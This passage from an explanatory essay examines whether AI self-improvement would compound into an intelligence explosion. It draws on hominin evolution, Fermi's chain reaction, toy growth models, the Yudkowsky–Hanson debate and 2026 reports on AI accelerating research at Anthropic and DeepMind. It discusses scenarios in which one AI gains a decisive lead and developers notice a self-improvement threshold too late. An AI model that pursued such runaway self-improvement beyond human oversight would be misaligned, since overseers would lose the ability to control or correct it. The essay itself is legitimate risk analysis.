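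These are good reasons to expect better minds to be worth having, but they don't show how much of human success came from better brains. Yudkowsky admits that claims about one-time gains are hard to test against records of growth. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* describes culture as a second evolutionary search, which runs on many brains at once and continues after they die. It treats the arrival of culture as a different kind of event from an increase in how much information individuals can exchange. If that is right, AIs could communicate far better than people without making a leap like the one that came with human culture.

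Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that humans advanced so quickly because culture let them pass on much more of what they learned. Almost everything other animals learn is lost when they die. AI training doesn't discard its results this way, so developers can't get a similar leap by fixing the same problem. Pope's argument removes one reason to expect a sudden leap in AI, but it doesn't address the record of brain growth.

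### Evolution was not trying to build engineers

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a related objection in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. A chimpanzee gains little from being good at technology or at building on others' knowledge, so natural selection had not selected for those abilities. Simple changes may have been able to improve them enormously. Once hominins began to benefit from such changes, progress could be very fast. Evolution also acts mainly on individuals, although intelligence benefits the group far more. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful all along, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow more smoothly.

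Yudkowsky had accepted much the same account of evolution in his 2002 chapter, but he concluded that engineers need not follow evolution's path. Christiano concludes that the speed of the human leap is little evidence about AI.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* finds Christiano's objection plausible but far from fully convincing. Culture may not have been very useful until other abilities were good enough to support it. For example, raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles the expected length of the chain of people who pass it on. So a small improvement could have a sudden effect even if selection had favoured culture throughout. Developers can also miss important ideas for years, as many did when they dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. The post gives only a 30% chance that people will continually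 pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs.

Christiano's objection weakens forecasts of a sudden jump more than it weakens the claim that returns did not drop off. Whatever traits selection favoured, a few hundred thousand generations of small changes turned an ape's brain into ours, so large gains were available somewhere near the chimpanzee level. Hominin evolution cannot show whether similar gains are available above the human level, so Yudkowsky relies on his fourth premise to argue that they are.

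### Lucky planets

Intelligence may almost never evolve, and our history may make it look much easier than it is, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where it did evolve. Yudkowsky, drawing on work by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, replies with an example about lockpickers. Each has five hours to open five locks, and each lock takes far longer than that on average. Hardly anyone succeeds. Those who do will, on average, have spent about as long on a lock that takes an average of ten hours as on one that takes a hundred, because they had to open both very quickly to finish in time.

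Likewise, where intelligence has evolved, the very unlikely steps toward it should be spread fairly evenly through the planet's history. With five such steps in four billion years, the chance that any particular one took five million years or less is about 0.6%, so the period from *Australopithecus* to humans looks too short to contain one. The chance that it took fifty million years or less is about 6%. Our ancestors were about as intelligent as mice fifty million years or so ago, and Yudkowsky calls such a step since then improbable but not quite impossible.

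This depends on when we start counting. If the lucky change could have happened in any reasonably clever monkey or ape, it had failed to happen for tens of millions of years before *Australopithecus* appeared, and the weaker figure better reflects the case against a hard step. The reply makes extreme luck in the last stage unlikely but cannot rule it out.

Yudkowsky imagines that if evolution faced a hard step before the mouse level, many weak programs would improve themselves for a while and then all get stuck at about the same point below that level. The first program to get past that point might improve easily from there. He was not very confident in this, and an obstacle for evolution need not be one for engineers.

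### What this says about the starting level

On this evidence, *Homo erectus* was less than two million years of natural selection away from us, but it could not redesign its own brain. An AI at a similar level might therefore be close to human intelligence and still depend on others to reach it. The fossil record gives some idea of how much improvement was possible, but not of how capable a mind must be to find the improvements itself.

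Yudkowsky's argument allows for this. He expects an AI working alone either to get stuck, if its changes are too weak compared with what evolution achieved over many generations, or to start improving rapidly. He expects only a narrow range of minds between these two to make slow, steady progress. Hominin evolution doesn't show where that range lies, and it could be above or below human level.

The argument is more relevant to how long an AI might stay below human level while people are improving it. In that case the programmers improve the AI from outside, as natural selection did with human ancestors. If Yudkowsky is right that the last stage is short for engineers too, they could take an AI from roughly the level of *Homo erectus* to that of a person fairly quickly, even if the AI contributed nothing. People might then get little warning from weaker systems, whether or not self-improvement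 can start below human level.

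## Whether the gains would compound

Once an AI helps to improve itself, the pace of improvement depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Yudkowsky calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment, where reinvestment means using thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. He describes this return in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* using k, a number from nuclear physics.

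### Fermi's pile

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The number k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If k is 0.5, a thousand neutrons lead to 500 more, then 250, and the reaction dies out after about 2,000 neutrons in total. If k is above 1, each round is larger than the last.

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, would pass 1 as they added the 57th layer. To hold the reaction back, the team inserted rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and later drew one out in steps. At each step the neutron level rose and then settled at a new steady value. This was because a few uranium atoms always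 split by themselves, and while k is below 1 the pile only multiplies the neutrons they release, by two if k is 0.5 and by ten if k is 0.9. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

At that point k was only 1.0006, and the growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. The "prompt" neutrons, which come out at once, gave a k of 0.9946 by themselves. If prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of the growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on k.

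For AI, k is how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces. An AI that can rewrite its software or rent more servers benefits quickly, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years. Yudkowsky uses Fermi's pile as an illustration, not as evidence that minds behave like uranium. He says nobody understands minds well enough to calculate k as Fermi did. He describes three cases.

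If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose an AI that does *w* units of work on itself gains only log(*w*) units of improvement, which it then adds to its work. With natural logarithms and a starting *w* of 1,000, the first return is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the return to 6.915, and the next round adds less than 0.00001. Chess gives this case some support, since each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant amount to a program's rating. But Yudkowsky notes that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than the hardware, and he thinks the hominin record is evidence against returns falling this steeply.

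If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, as it takes over more of the work. If prompt k is far above 1, there is an intelligence explosion, in which the first AI to get sustained returns improves vastly before anyone else catches up.

### People and AI working together

A seed AI would have programmers working on it as well, and a small model, which is only an illustration and not Yudkowsky's own, can include them. Let *C* be the improvement accumulated so far and *C*^*b* the AI's ability to produce more. People contribute a steady amount *h*, and *a* converts the AI's ability into progress. The rate of improvement is then

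d*C*/d*t* = *h* + *aC*^*b*

The exponent *b* says how many times the AI's ability doubles when *C* doubles. With no human help (*h* = 0), *a* = 1 and *C* = 1 at the start, it makes a large difference:

| Exponent | *C* after 0.5 time units | After 0.9 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 12 |
| *b* = 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 148 |
| *b* = 2 | 2 | 10 | Already past every limit, at *t* = 1 |

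Growth is slower than exponential when *b* is below 1 and exponential when *b* is 1. When *b* is above 1, the solution reaches infinity in a finite time. In reality, something would stop the growth first, such as a shortage of chips.

Now suppose people contribute *h* = 10, with *a* = *b* = 1 and *C* starting at 1 again. The AI does 1/11 (9%) of the work at first. It does half once *C* reaches 10, which takes 0.6 time units, compared with 2.3 if the AI worked alone. An AI can therefore go from doing a small share of the work to doing half of it quite quickly, mostly because of the work people do.

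This model has no minimum level below which an AI can't improve itself. An AI that starts alone at *C* = 0.001 still reaches 10, after 9.2 time units. Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI working alone will either get stuck or break through requires such a minimum. Suppose it is *C* = 5. An AI that starts below 5 with no help never improves. With people contributing 10, however, *C* passes 5 after 0.4 time units and reaches 10 after 0.69, compared with 0.6 when there is no minimum. So the minimum matters a great deal for an AI working alone but may hardly matter for one with a large company working on it.

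### One AI or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky, doubted that any single system would pull far ahead. As Yudkowsky describes this view, one AI is a small part of a world full of people and other AIs, and it gains more by selling an innovation than by keeping it. Most of its improvements come from outside, and those who fall behind catch up by importing what others have learned. Hanson predicted that the world economy would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year, with no one project in control.

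Yudkowsky agreed that a lot depends on whether improvements spread. In 2013 China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily adopt knowledge that already existed. Hominins kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because their useful mutations never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. He replied to Hanson that large enough returns would let one AI win whether or not improvements spread, and that a lead of seven days could be decisive if the last stage of improvement was steep enough.

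Neither picture fully describes the leading AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up its competitors. Such secrecy makes a local takeoff more likely, but it is worthwhile only if competitors could use the information in their own systems, as Hanson assumes.

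### Diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether returns could stay high for long enough. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest part of a process holds back the rest, and that computing eventually meets physical limits. He also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to the hardware and software behind it.

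Computer chips are a good test of the first point. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But over the same period, the number of transistors rose more than a millionfold, or about 20 doublings, while the number of researchers needed for each one doubled only about four times. If every five doublings in transistor count had made the researchers twice as productive, the same number of people could have kept up the pace.

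Human researchers didn't improve that much, because better chips can't be put into their heads, but an AI runs on the chips, so it might. Thorstad's doubt about proportional growth applies to this step, since exponentially more computing has brought only fairly steady gains in games and weather forecasting. But test scores don't measure research output. An AI that needs half as much computing as before can still do twice as much work of the same quality on the same chips.

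Economists and AI forecasters have tried to estimate whether that is enough. They use *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and *r* corresponds to *b* in the model above. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling of cumulative effort takes 13% less time than the one before, while at 0.8 it would take 15% more. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, so the median is slightly above the threshold and the range includes both outcomes. They gave about a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress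 more than ten.

Extra AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and the forecast depends heavily on how much they could do with limited computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from four AI companies' spending on staff and computing between 2014 and 2024. In their main analysis, researchers could readily substitute for computing. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for the rising cost of experiments on the largest models, researchers could hardly substitute for it. The data cover too few companies and years to show which analysis is right.

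### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When the company surveyed 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company also thinks is somewhat high.

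Writing code is only part of the work. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled what the eightfold rise implies for the speed of research. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on other work, and each piece of code still requires as much of that work as before. Then even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore means that AI has cut the other work too, or that engineers now write a lot of code that needs less of it, and probably both. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Without AI, the company would probably not have attempted it.

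METR ran a better test by looking at the models themselves. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

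A doubled pace is good evidence that AI now contributes a lot to its own development, but weaker evidence that the gains compound. Fermi's neutron level also rose every time he moved the rod, and it levelled off each time until k passed 1. If people are the steady source and k is 0.5, progress settles at twice the speed they could manage alone. We could conclude that k is above 1 only if the pace kept rising without more people or computing power. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check the reasons because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

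Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own work in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report that found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. AI was automating some parts of it, with people still involved. Yet on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). There the phrase covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much looser standard than an AI that improves itself. AI can meet that standard without measurably changing the overall pace of research.

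### What people still decide

AI does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that these speed-ups don't carry over to real training.

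Claude has also run a whole project after people chose the problem and the scoring. The project tested how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model could do with correct answers. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. The method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so the agents made more progress on the test than on the underlying problem.

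Finding a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents could match a training technique that people had recently invented and the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts produced 15% of its benefit, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing.

The evidence on choosing what to do next is more mixed. This judgement matters for the dispute about chips, because an AI that chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. Anthropic picked 129 points in real research sessions where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time.

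It is difficult even to measure how well a model judges whole research proposals. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from experienced researchers' preferences within 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with those preferences about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a model that disagrees with the test is not always wrong.

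People still choose most of the problems, decide which results to trust and notice when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic argues that this may not slow progress much, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Its own experience partly contradicts this, since human review became a bottleneck as engineers produced more code, though Claude now does some of the reviewing.

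In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models have become central to building their successors, but he expects many obstacles and predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect. He argues that agents are good at improving a single measure, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Adding agents also helps less and less, in his view, because similar models propose similar things and few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day to give them. He expects companies to keep people in charge of experiments that cost billions of dollars.

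The first two obstacles concern ability, so better models might remove them. The third is a choice, and a company could hand those decisions to its AI if the AI made better ones. It would be under pressure to do so if a competitor already had.

### Training instead of rewriting

None of these systems improves in the way Yudkowsky described in 2002. Claude writes code and runs experiments that help people train another model, rather than redesigning a faulty part of its own network. Most of the other model's ability comes from adjusting billions of numbers to fit an enormous amount of data.

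Yudkowsky recognised early that large gains could come this way. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he discussed a DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go without studying human games and, within days, surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A fixed procedure did the training, so this was weak self-improvement in his terms, but he took it as evidence against Hanson because one simple design had progressed rapidly without an economy contributing parts. He admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo, and said that reality had turned out more extreme than his position. Hanson replied that success at one game is weak evidence of how many different tools a general intelligence needs. Language models have since weakened that reply, because one kind of network now writes code, proves theorems and plans experiments.

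By 2025 training had become central to Yudkowsky's argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe modern AIs as "grown, not crafted", because engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers but not what the finished numbers do. The book warns about superintelligence built with anything like current methods, so its argument doesn't require an AI that can rewrite itself.

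This takes away one advantage Yudkowsky had expected a seed AI to have. Its programmers were going to write it in parts it could learn to read, but a trained network can understand its own workings little better than they can. It can still help train a better successor, but each round takes weeks or months instead of the hours a change to its code might need, much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. Training also lets people raise an AI's general ability a long way before it can change anything important about itself. If there is a minimum level for self-improvement, an AI could pass it during an ordinary training run, and its developers might find out only when they put it to work on the next one.
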